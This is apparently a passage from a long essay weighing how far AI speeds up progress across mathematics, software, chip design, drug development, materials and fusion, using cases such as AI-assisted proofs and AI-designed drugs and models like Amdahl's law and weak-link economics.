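The check in Lean gave mathematicians confidence in the result, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), but a dispute over credit followed. OpenAI began its effort after hearing a rumour that turned out to be about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had solved a related problem. OpenAI says its researchers and agents never saw the pair's unpublished work, but it could not rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products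 had helped to improve its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raised a wider question of trust, since researchers may hesitate to work on unpublished discoveries with tools controlled by a competitor for the same discovery.

Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result on 20 November, a flow that breaks down with no outside force. It would prove C as well, because a force of zero satisfies the official wording. They used a computer to build an approximate solution and then argued that an exact one lies close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, calls the general strategy clear but says the paper needs more work before it is a proper, professionally written proof. The paper comes with Lean code, but Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may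 solve their hardest problems* reported in late November that the team had not yet released a numerical certificate that the proof depends on. Until outsiders can check that certificate, this claim is less well supported than OpenAI's.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from a well-understood "trivial" set. If it is true, the prime numbers stray from their average distribution as little as possible. On the same day as the new Navier–Stokes paper, Alpöge announced that he had proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's AI model Claude. He posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code.

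The organisations that develop Lean and Mathlib certified the proof a day later. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran it through several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a log of his own checks, which unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) summarises. All 175,187 files passed, and the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, with no hidden assumptions. His checks also covered a generalised version of the hypothesis for a family of related functions, though not the broadest version proposed.

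The theorem matches the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, so Alpöge did not choose a convenient wording. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal statement for that library more than a year earlier.

Almost nobody doubts that the proof is correct, but nobody fully understands it. Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end and admitted he was not expert in some parts of the argument. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Oxford mathematician James Maynard also noted that no human yet fully understands the proof, and he was excited by the result but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026), the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement a moment of enormous historic significance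 and expects the road to human understanding to be arduous. The institute has not awarded the prize, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians.

Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a rival proof without AI, in a draft of about 900 pages. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reports that other mathematicians received the draft months before Alpöge's announcement and are still working through it. The 17 million lines took a day to certify because no person had to read them.

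### Software

Programmers can check code by compiling it and running tests, which is less conclusive than a Lean proof because tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. The check is strongest when a correct version of the program already exists. For example, Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, and in July 2026 its developers used AI to port it from the Zig language to Rust, whose compiler rejects many common memory errors before a program runs. The old version shows what the new one should do with any input, so the developers did not need to specify its behaviour again and could reuse tests that the old version passes. Such a port can make a program safer and easier to maintain, but the program is meant to work the same way for users as before.

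AI writes much of the code at AI companies, but the wider industry is a better place to test whether more code leads to more products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads.

Producing a release involves more than writing code. People also have to decide what to build, review the changes, fit them into the existing program and find the faults that the tests missed. Suppose that writing code originally took 36 percent of the work on each release. If AI made that part 2.8 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole job would go only 1.3 times as fast, which is the gap that the economists found. Some of the extra activity may also be worth little, because programmers who can produce code with little effort will try more things and throw more of them away.

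Downloads depend on whether people want the software, which a compiler can't check. Users have limited time and may already have a program that does the job.

### Chip design

To design a chip, engineers describe its logic in code, turn that code into a network of components, arrange the components on the chip and connect them with wires. AI has helped most clearly with the logic, where software can test whether a changed circuit still behaves like the original. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists hardware circuits among AlphaEvolve's applications. In the best-known case, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips, and Google's engineers accepted the change after checks showed that the circuit still worked.

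Chip layouts are harder to judge. Floorplanning means placing a chip's large blocks, mostly memory, and a good arrangement makes the chip smaller, faster and less power-hungry. Nobody knows those figures exactly until other software has placed and wired everything else, which can take many hours, so an AI system trains on rough estimates such as total wire length. Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues at Google reported in *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design* (2021) that their AI system took under six hours to produce floorplans that matched or beat those of human experts.

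In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues tried to reproduce Google's reinforcement learning method and found that a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, usually did better. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied that the critics had skipped the system's pre-training on earlier chips, used far less computing power and tested it on outdated designs. They also pointed out that Google had used the system's layouts in several generations of its AI chips.

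Google's use of the method is good evidence that it produces workable chips, but not that it beats the best alternative, since Google has not published those designs for others to try. The dispute has lasted years because the two sides have no shared, easy-to-run test comparable to Lean.

Once a chip layout is finished, a factory has to make the masks that project the pattern onto silicon, process the wafers over several months, then cut, package and test the chips. If engineers find a serious fault at that point, they may need new masks and another production run. AI design tools do not shorten these steps. A better layout makes better use of the transistors a factory can already produce, but it does not make them smaller, and smaller transistors drove the doublings in chip density that Bloom and colleagues measured.

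### Technology or an input to technology

Few of these results are technologies themselves. Progress in mathematics could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering, as Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests, but other people must first build on the theorems, and in medicine that work includes laboratory experiments. The Riemann hypothesis has no immediate practical applications, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Mathematicians had long believed it and had proved many results by assuming it was true, so the certificate alone changes little. The proof's methods may matter more, but people will have to understand them before using them elsewhere, unless AI systems learn to apply them on their own. The Navier–Stokes result, which shows where the equations fail, is also of little direct help in designing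 a wing.

A better circuit becomes technology once a factory builds it into a chip. AI's work can reach users fastest through software, which needs no factory, but even there releases have risen much less than coding. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that mathematics, computing and simulation could supply most of their century of progress. But their equation measures technology by economic output, so a proof adds nothing until someone uses it.

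## Medicine, materials and energy

In medicine, materials and energy, a computer can propose a design but can rarely prove that it works. Someone has to make the compound, give it to patients or build the machine. AI has clearly made proposing designs faster, but there is much less evidence that it has shortened the later steps, even in medicine, where companies and researchers have collected the most data.

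### Protein shapes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. The AI system AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the amino acids. In a 2020 competition, teams predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that AlphaFold's median error in placing the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

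AlphaFold learned from the shapes of roughly 100,000 different proteins, which laboratories had worked out over several decades. Few other fields have such a large archive of correct answers. Knowing a protein's shape also does not answer the main medical question, which is whether blocking the protein would help a patient.

It can be hard to tell how much AI contributed to a biological discovery. In September 2026 Reuters reported Anthropic's announcement that Claude had helped discover a novel enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen had, by its own account, studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If that is right, the discovery rested on years of human research and doesn't show how much time Claude saved.

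### From target to approved drug

A drug project usually begins with a target, most often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, then improve the molecule over many rounds of making and testing. Animal tests follow, then three phases of trials in people, and finally a regulator reviews the drug. The trial figures below come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as given in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The time before trials comes from *AI in Drug Discovery*, and the review times are the FDA's goals.

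| Stage | People tested | Usual time | Share that move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target to first trial | none | 3 to 6 years | – |
| Phase 1: safety and dose | 20 to 100 | several months | about 70% |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit | up to several hundred | several months to 2 years | about 33% |
| Phase 3: large comparison | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25 to 30% |
| FDA review | none | 6 to 10 months, after a 60-day check of the application | – |

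The phases do not run back to back, because companies need time to analyse results, raise money and recruit patients. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. Cancer drugs take longer. According to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, their three trial phases average 10.8 years and $671 million, including the cost of failed programmes. Even if AI eliminated the time before trials, a medicine invented at the start of Amodei's compressed century would need most or all of those 5 to 10 years to reach patients, unless trials also became faster.

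Scientists at some of the largest drug companies say AI has cut the time to produce a new molecule and move it into trials by as much as half, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). Novo Nordisk used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing molecules, at eight weeks each. With AI it needs three rounds of four weeks, which would reduce the total from about 64 weeks to 12. In the clinical stage, Sanofi skipped a dose-selection study for an asthma drug, lunsekimig, and estimates that this saved at least a year.

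These are the companies' own accounts, and none includes a comparison group. The number of AI-enabled drugs in trials grew slowly, from around 117 to 129, in the eight months to March 2026, and most are still in early phases. Waqas Haque, an oncologist who helped compile the count, expects a sharp rise within three years. He may be right, since a molecule designed with 2026 tools is unlikely to have reached a trial yet.

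### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is one of the best tests of an AI-designed drug in patients, because AI helped choose both the target and the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs. Approved drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

Software from Insilico Medicine identified a protein called TNIK as a target for treating fibrosis. According to the trial's lead investigator, nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before. A generative AI system then proposed molecules with one section that bonds to the protein's "hinge" and a water-repelling section that fills a deep pocket beside it. Going from finding the target to choosing a candidate for preclinical testing took about 18 months, according to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people followed.

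The phase 2a trial, which Xu, Ren and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in June 2025, enrolled 71 patients at 21 sites in China. The researchers randomly assigned them to a placebo or one of three doses (30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day or 60 mg once a day) for 12 weeks. Patients could continue their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, and *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* describes the drug as tolerable, with rare side effects including liver problems and diarrhoea.

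The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a deep breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the 60 mg group and fell by an average of 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group. Both averages are uncertain because each group had only about 18 patients. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and from −116 to 76 millilitres for the placebo. These ranges overlap, so the true benefit could be much smaller than the averages suggest. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years, and AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the researchers asked for longer and larger trials.

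The phase 3 trial is meant to settle the matter by comparing rentosertib with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. It will run at 47 centres, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*, and its main measure is how fast lung capacity declines in a year. No algorithm can shorten a one-year measurement, although a better early indicator of benefit might one day replace it. The first patient received the drug in September 2026, 22 months after Insilico announced the main phase 2a results in November 2024, so the wait between the two trials was longer than the AI-assisted design work. The lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval three to four years after the start of phase 3 "under favorable conditions", according to Insilico Medicine (2026). That would be 2029 or 2030.

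### How often AI-derived drugs succeed

A single drug is little evidence of AI's general effect on success rates. The most widely cited evidence is a Boston Consulting Group analysis of molecules from companies built around AI. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 of these molecules had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023 and 21 had succeeded, or almost 90 percent. The usual rate is 40 to 65 percent. In phase 2, about 40 percent of a smaller group succeeded, which is ordinary according to the analysis.

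The pattern makes sense given what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests whether a molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and clears it, and AI can predict such properties from large chemical datasets. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps people with the disease. There is much less data on that question, and for a new target there are no past patients to learn from.

*Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives usual success rates of 52 percent in phase 1, 28.9 percent in phase 2 and 8.1 percent overall. If the phase 1 gain to 87.5 percent is real and the success rates of later stages stay the same, the overall rate would rise to 13.6 percent, from about one drug in twelve to one in seven. That would be a good return for a drug company, but it would not shorten the trials of the drugs that succeed.

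There are reasons to doubt the gain. With only 24 molecules, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 68 and 97 percent. Andreas Bender and his co-authors argue that most AI-derived programmes work on well-understood biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely anyway. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* is less favourable than the Boston analysis, concluding that AI-derived compounds move through trials at about the same rate as others. It cites DSP-1181, which its developers dropped after phase 1 even though it appeared safe. The phase 2 comparison is also inconclusive, since 40 percent is ordinary by one estimate of the usual rate and well above average by another, and there are too few molecules to decide between them.

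### Whether any has reached the market

As of November 2026, the FDA had not approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill that Takeda is developing. The company expects an FDA decision in the first quarter of 2027, based on trials in nearly 3,000 patients. In a separate comparison, 36.5 percent of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9 percent on deucravacitinib, an older approved drug, according to HealthDay's *EADV* (2026).

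That is strong evidence that zasocitinib works, but AI's role is disputed. Nimbus, the company that discovered the drug, combined physics-based simulation with machine learning, and there is no agreed standard for calling a drug "AI-discovered". Both drugs in the comparison block the same protein, TYK2, so the computers helped find a better molecule for a target doctors already had reason to trust.

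In 2026, China's regulator gave conditional approval to Mprosevir, an AI-assisted drug for mild to moderate COVID-19 in adults. Its developers started with a library of 49 billion molecules, each tagged with a strand of DNA as a barcode. They mixed the molecules with a protein the coronavirus needs to multiply, then used the barcodes to identify those that stuck to it. An AI model cut more than 100 promising candidates to nine in a few days, according to Pharmvestnik's *Китай одобрил первый в мире ИИ-препарат от COVID-19*. The researchers chose one and spent two years refining it, according to RT en Español's *China da luz verde a su primer medicamento* (2026).

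*Primer fármaco innovador de China desarrollado con ayuda de la IA* (2026) reports that mprosevir took three and a half years from the discovery of the candidate to the end of trials. The article comes from state media and repeats the developers' account. The frequent comparison with the 10 to 15 years a drug usually takes is unfair, because those years include finding a target, and Pfizer's Paxlovid already acted on the same viral protein in 2021. Mprosevir was still developed quickly by ordinary standards, but its history doesn't show how much of the speed came from AI.

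### Skill at the laboratory bench

Carrying out the experiments that AI suggests takes skill, much of it manual. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI could supply that skill. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. Half could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they worked on tasks such as growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus used in research, without human guidance, protocols or instructions on which materials to use.

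Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the AI group, 69 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

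Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, though it made a large one unlikely, at least for the models of 2025. This matters for misuse as well as invention. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. Models have improved a great deal since the trial, and trained scientists may gain more than beginners because they can recognise a wrong answer. But the models in the trial had done very well on written biology tests, and those high scores did not lead to a similar benefit in the lab.

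### Crystals and robotic laboratories

Batteries, solar cells and computer chips all depend on inorganic crystals. A crystal is stable if it does not tend to break down into lower-energy compounds. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (2023), Merchant, Batzner and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a system called GNoME to predict a crystal's energy. GNoME chose promising candidates, a slower physics calculation checked them, and the results became new training data. The team reported 381,000 new stable crystals; about 48,000 were known before. Other laboratories had already independently made 736 of the predicted structures.

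In a 2024 article in *Chemistry of Materials*, the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri reviewed the predictions and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful at the same time. Many were slight variations on known crystals, and others contained scarce radioactive elements that nobody would build a product from. Google DeepMind stood by its paper and pointed to the hundreds of predicted materials that laboratories had made. Both sides can be right, because the list is a good guide to which crystals might exist but does not include how to make them or what they would be good for.

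A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, tried to make such crystals. Its robots mix powders, heat them in furnaces and scan the product with X-rays, and its software tries another recipe if the result is poor. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) reported in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* that it made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) re-examined the X-ray data in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* and concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials. They argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes, it had probably made a known compound whose atoms were mixed at random, which the software had misidentified as the ordered target crystal. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, accepted that a person could analyse the samples better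 but maintained that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots had sped up the mixing and heating, but identifying the products was the weak point.

For a few months, the best evidence that AI helps working scientists invent came from *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), a paper on materials research by a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It described 1,018 scientists at a large company who supposedly discovered 44 percent more materials and filed 39 percent more patents after receiving an AI tool. In May 2025, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the research and asked for the paper to be withdrawn. The paper's figures still circulate, but they are not reliable evidence.

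Robotic laboratories have since done better on goals that a machine can measure. *Delocalized, asynchronous, closed-loop discovery of organic laser emitters* (Strieth-Kalthoff, Hao and colleagues, 2024) describes how laboratories in several countries, linked through shared planning software, found 21 new laser materials that matched the best known. In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins without living cells. The model designed six rounds of experiments, totaling more than 36,000 reactions, and OpenAI reported that the cost of making a test protein fell by 40 percent. People still maintained the equipment and prepared the supplies. The results were also unusually easy to measure, because the machines could measure the protein in every reaction, whereas it is much harder to measure whether a new battery material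 will survive ten years in a car.

### Fusion power

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the sun does. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnets to hold the fuel as a plasma, an electrically charged gas hotter than the sun's core. If the plasma touches the wall, it cools and may damage the machine, so a controller must adjust the magnets thousands of times a second.

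Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a neural network in a simulator to control the plasma in a tokamak. The network tried out voltages on simulated magnets and received a reward for keeping the plasma close to a requested shape. The team then ran the network on a real tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland, without further training. The network read 92 measurements and set 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the machine at once. Engineers had previously designed a set of separate controllers for this work.

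The simulator mattered because the Lausanne machine can hold a plasma for only about three seconds and then needs about 15 minutes to cool down. At four attempts an hour, a million practice runs would take more than 28 years. The approach works because physicists can simulate the plasma's shape fairly accurately, but they cannot do this for everything inside a reactor.

Better control removes one obstacle to fusion power, but most of the others involve construction. The partners in ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, signed their agreement in 2006. Under the managers' 2024 schedule, research is due to start in 2034 and full fusion fuel is due to be used for the first time in 2039. ITER will not generate electricity. A power plant would also need walls that survive years of neutron bombardment, a way to make its own tritium (a scarce form of hydrogen) from lithium,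 and equipment to turn the heat into electricity. AI may help design all of these, but engineers will still have to build the parts and run them for years to learn whether they last.

### How far "every" holds

The table ranks the physical fields, along with mathematics, software and chip design, by how quickly people can find out whether an idea works, from fastest to slowest. The times come mainly from the cases above, while the costs and the share of physical work are rough judgements.

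| Field | Time to get feedback | Cost of a test | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Mathematics | seconds to about a day for a Lean proof | computing time | almost none |
| 2. Software | seconds to hours for tests, months for users' verdict | computing time | almost none |
| 3. Chip design | hours for a layout, months for a finished chip | computing time, then masks and a production run | little until manufacture |
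| 4. Materials | days for a sample, years for proof that it lasts | materials, furnace and laboratory time | most of it |
| 5. Drug molecules | about four weeks a round | making and testing a batch of compounds | most of it |
| 6. Medicines in patients | 12 weeks to several years a trial | up to hundreds of millions of dollars for all three phases | nearly all of it |
| 7. Fusion power | minutes for a control test, decades for a plant | billions of dollars for a new machine | nearly all of it |

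AI helps with some step in all seven fields in the table, so it advances "every technology" in that limited sense. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that people get working technology much sooner in each field. AI has solved whole problems in mathematics. It has raised software output, but by far less than it has raised the amount of coding. In the fields further down the table, nearly all the gains are in early steps such as choosing a molecule, listing crystals or controlling a plasma. The tests that decide whether a product works take about as long as before, with few exceptions, such as Sanofi's skipped study.

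AI can make large advances even where feedback is slow. One measurement could take months in AlphaFold's field, but AlphaFold succeeded because it could learn from the many protein structures that laboratories had already measured. Fusion researchers used a good simulator to avoid waiting for their slow machine. AI could therefore move quickly in other physical fields that have a large archive or an accurate simulation, and clinical trials might become faster if researchers could predict from early signs which patients a drug will help. The seven rows also leave out most of the physical economy, including farming, construction and transport. A plant breeder still has to wait for a growing season to see what a new variety yields.

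## How the slowest step limits progress

AI speeds up some steps of a project far more than others, so the project as a whole gains much less than its fastest step does. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors help only with the part of a program that can run in parallel. Suppose AI speeds up a share a of a project, measured in time, and makes that share s times as fast. Then

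overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

The bracket gives the remaining time as a fraction of the original, with 1 − a for the steps AI doesn't speed up and a/s for those it does. If AI does half of a 100-day project 100 times as fast, the project takes 50.5 days and the speed-up is about 2. If AI does 80 percent of it at that speed, the project takes 20.8 days and the speed-up is about 4.8. Infinitely fast AI would raise these speed-ups only to 2 and 5. A tenfold speed-up with s = 100 requires AI to do about 91 percent of the work.

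The formula assumes that the steps run one after another and that AI leaves the remaining steps unchanged. The share a also grows as AI learns to do more, which raises the limit. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, suggests estimating a from tests that break research into small graded tasks. One such test, PaperBench, splits the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks, and the best AI system in 2025 could do 21 percent of them. If those tasks took 21 percent of the time, doing them instantly would make replication about 1.3 times as fast. Models have improved a great deal since, and nobody has comparable figures for most fields.

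### One drug and many drugs

At the midpoints of the usual ranges, a drug takes about 4.5 years to get from target to first trial and another 7.5 years to get through trials and review, or 12 years in all. If AI halves the time before the first trial, as some large drug companies say it has, the project takes 9.75 years, which is 1.2 times as fast. If AI makes that stage 100 times as fast, it shrinks to about 16 days, but the drug still needs a little over 7.5 years, so the whole project is only 1.6 times as fast.

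Part of the 7.5 years is spent waiting rather than testing. If every trial phase took the shortest time in its usual range, with no gaps between phases and a quick review, trials and review would take about two years and eight months. If the early steps were also instant, the whole project would go 4.5 times as fast. AI might help close the gaps, for example by finding suitable patients or preparing documents, but it could not speed up the project beyond that without changing the trials themselves.

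A company can still finish more projects a year without finishing any of them sooner. Suppose it puts 12 new drugs into trials each year and about one in twelve succeeds, the usual rate, so it gets roughly one approval a year. If AI doubles the number of good candidates, the company can start 24 trials a year and eventually get two approvals a year. But each drug still spends 7.5 years in trials, so the first extra approval is that far away. The company also needs twice as many patients, doctors and trial sites, which AI does not supply.

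Better candidates would increase approvals without extra trials. If the success rate rose from 8.1 to 13.6 percent, as the disputed gain in phase 1 would imply, the same 12 starts would produce 1.6 approvals a year.

The time each project takes matters more when projects build on one another. A hundred unrelated drugs can go through trials side by side, but a drug that builds on the lessons of an earlier one has to wait for them. At 12 years a round, a century allows eight rounds of learning from approved drugs, while a decade at 7.5 years a round allows only one. Researchers often learn enough from a phase 2 trial to begin the next drug, so the real difference is smaller, but a decade with ten times as many projects still would not match a century of medical progress.

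### When thinking can replace experiments

A laboratory can often do better than Amdahl's formula implies, because it can use extra thinking to get by with fewer experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If research needs thinking T and experiments E in equal measure, a standard formula for its output is

output = (½T^θ + ½E^θ)^(1/θ), where θ = (σ − 1)/σ

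The table shows what happens when thinking grows 100-fold and experiments do not grow at all.

| Elasticity σ | Output rises | Ceiling with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (very hard to substitute) | 1.35-fold | 1.35-fold |
| 0.5 (hard) | 2-fold | 2-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | none |
| 2 (easy) | 30-fold | none |

At σ = 0.5, the formula becomes a harmonic mean, which gives the same answer as Amdahl's law. When σ is below 1, the scarce input caps output no matter how much of the plentiful input is added.

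This matters for the argument that AI will bring a century of progress in ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for slow experiments by requiring ten times as much research effort, as if enough thinking could always make up for the delay. That works if σ is 1 or more. If σ is below 1 and experiments do not grow, even the 100-trillion-fold rise in effort in their aggressive case faces the same limit on progress as a thousandfold rise.

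The best direct evidence on σ in research comes from Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), who studied hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found σ below 1 in all of them, with a median of about 0.5. But they measured how well researchers on a team substitute for one another, not how well machines substitute for experiments. Benjamin Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. Similarly, telescopes and microscopes far outperform the eye, but other steps still limit research.

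His model lets a laboratory shift its budget between tasks, which raises the maximum speed-up. Machines and other non-labour costs take about a third of research spending. If all those inputs became infinitely good and σ were 0.5, Amdahl's formula would give a speed-up of 1.5. The laboratory could also spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which would multiply progress by another 1.5, for a total of 2.25. If AI could do only half of the non-labour tasks, because the rest involve things such as particle accelerators and buildings, the total would be 1.44. Money helps less when the slowest step is waiting, since a bigger budget cannot make a 52-week measurement finish in 26.

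Progress speeds up much more once AI also takes over work that human researchers do now. If the machines were infinitely good, automating a quarter of that work would speed up progress at most fourfold, and automating 90 percent would speed it up as much as 225-fold. A tenfold speed-up would require automating slightly more than half. A "country of geniuses", Amodei's phrase for millions of brilliant AI systems in a data centre, would therefore fall short of tenfold if more than half of researchers' tasks must be done by hand or in a laboratory. Benjamin Jones says much smaller accelerations would still have profound effects in the long run, although he expects the initial gain to fade in fields where ideas get harder to find.

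The same model gives different answers for fields where thinking makes up nearly all the work, such as mathematics or software design, and for fields like drug development or particle physics. How much this uneven progress matters depends on how the fields combine. In reply to the bottleneck argument, MacAskill and Moorhouse say that overall progress is an average across technologies, so the slowest fields do not hold it back. Benjamin Jones thinks they do, because people need food, care and housing as well as software, and cheap software cannot replace the rest. He calls this a "double bottleneck", one inside each research project and another in the economy that uses the results. MacAskill and Moorhouse are right to use an average if progress means a longer list of inventions, but their equation measures technology by economic output, and on that measure Jones has the stronger argument.

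### Weak links across the economy

Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treated AI as the latest stage in the long process of automating tasks. They found that the remaining human tasks could hold growth down even as automation spread, but that growth could become explosive if AI took over every task in both production and research.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimate how much "weak links", the tasks that everything else depends on, limit the gains from automation. If machines became infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of GDP, output would be multiplied by (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where σ measures how easily some tasks can substitute for others. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so unlimited free software would add about 2 percent to output at σ = 0.5. They guess that AI could do the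 thinking work behind about a third of GDP. Automating that third without limit would add less than a fifth to output at σ = 0.3, but would multiply it by 3.4 at σ = 0.75.

Jones and Tonetti use an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Many studies of how machines replace workers put the elasticity below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that it must be lower still for single tasks. They also cite evidence from computers. Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, yet the share of income that American businesses pay for computers has fallen from 4.3 to 3.0 percent, as expected when substitution is hard. But the 0.3 figure applies to an economy with a fixed division of work between people and machines. Over time, firms move tasks from one to the other, which makes substitution easier than 0.3 suggests.

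Their simulations allow for that by letting automation produce ideas that lead to more automation. In one run, machines improve relative to people at the pace American business has seen since 1950. Income per person in 2060 is then only 13 percent higher than it would be on the old trend. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth reaches about 10 percent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. (An infinite income really means that the model has broken down, but it signals very fast growth.)

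If people must always do 5 percent of tasks, unlimited automation of the other 95 percent raises output about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3, and growth then slows to the rate at which people improve. The paper is a preliminary draft, and its history of automation relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each period. The two economists call this step heroic. The choice between the two runs matters more than these details, and the past can't show which one AI will resemble. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the gap between economists' small forecasts and AI companies' large ones to weak links.

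Some of AI's dangers could arrive quickly even if its benefits arrive slowly, because the weak links that limit progress may not limit harm. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that a chain with many essential links is also easy to break. An AI system that excelled only at software could add little to GDP and still help someone hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

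### Why adoption may take decades

An invention that passes all its tests still has to reach people. In 2025 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology", meaning it will spread as electricity and computers did and people will remain in charge of it. They argue that invention, innovation and diffusion each have a speed limit. In their view, most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, such as new language models. Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, gives law firms' mass adoption of an AI research tool as an example of the diffusion still to come.

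In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades." He compares AI to electricity, which brought its full gains only after owners rebuilt their factories. Likewise, even with a better AI model, a bank or hospital would have to change its procedures, training and legal responsibilities to get the full benefit.

The pair restated their view in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which describes a long chain of causes between what AI can do and what it does to society. They write that people cannot predict a technology's effects from its logic. Few people foresaw how common AI companions would become, for example, while the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not materialised. Companions also show a limit of their argument, because a person can start talking to a chatbot in minutes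 without any organisation having to change first, and effects of that kind don't take decades.

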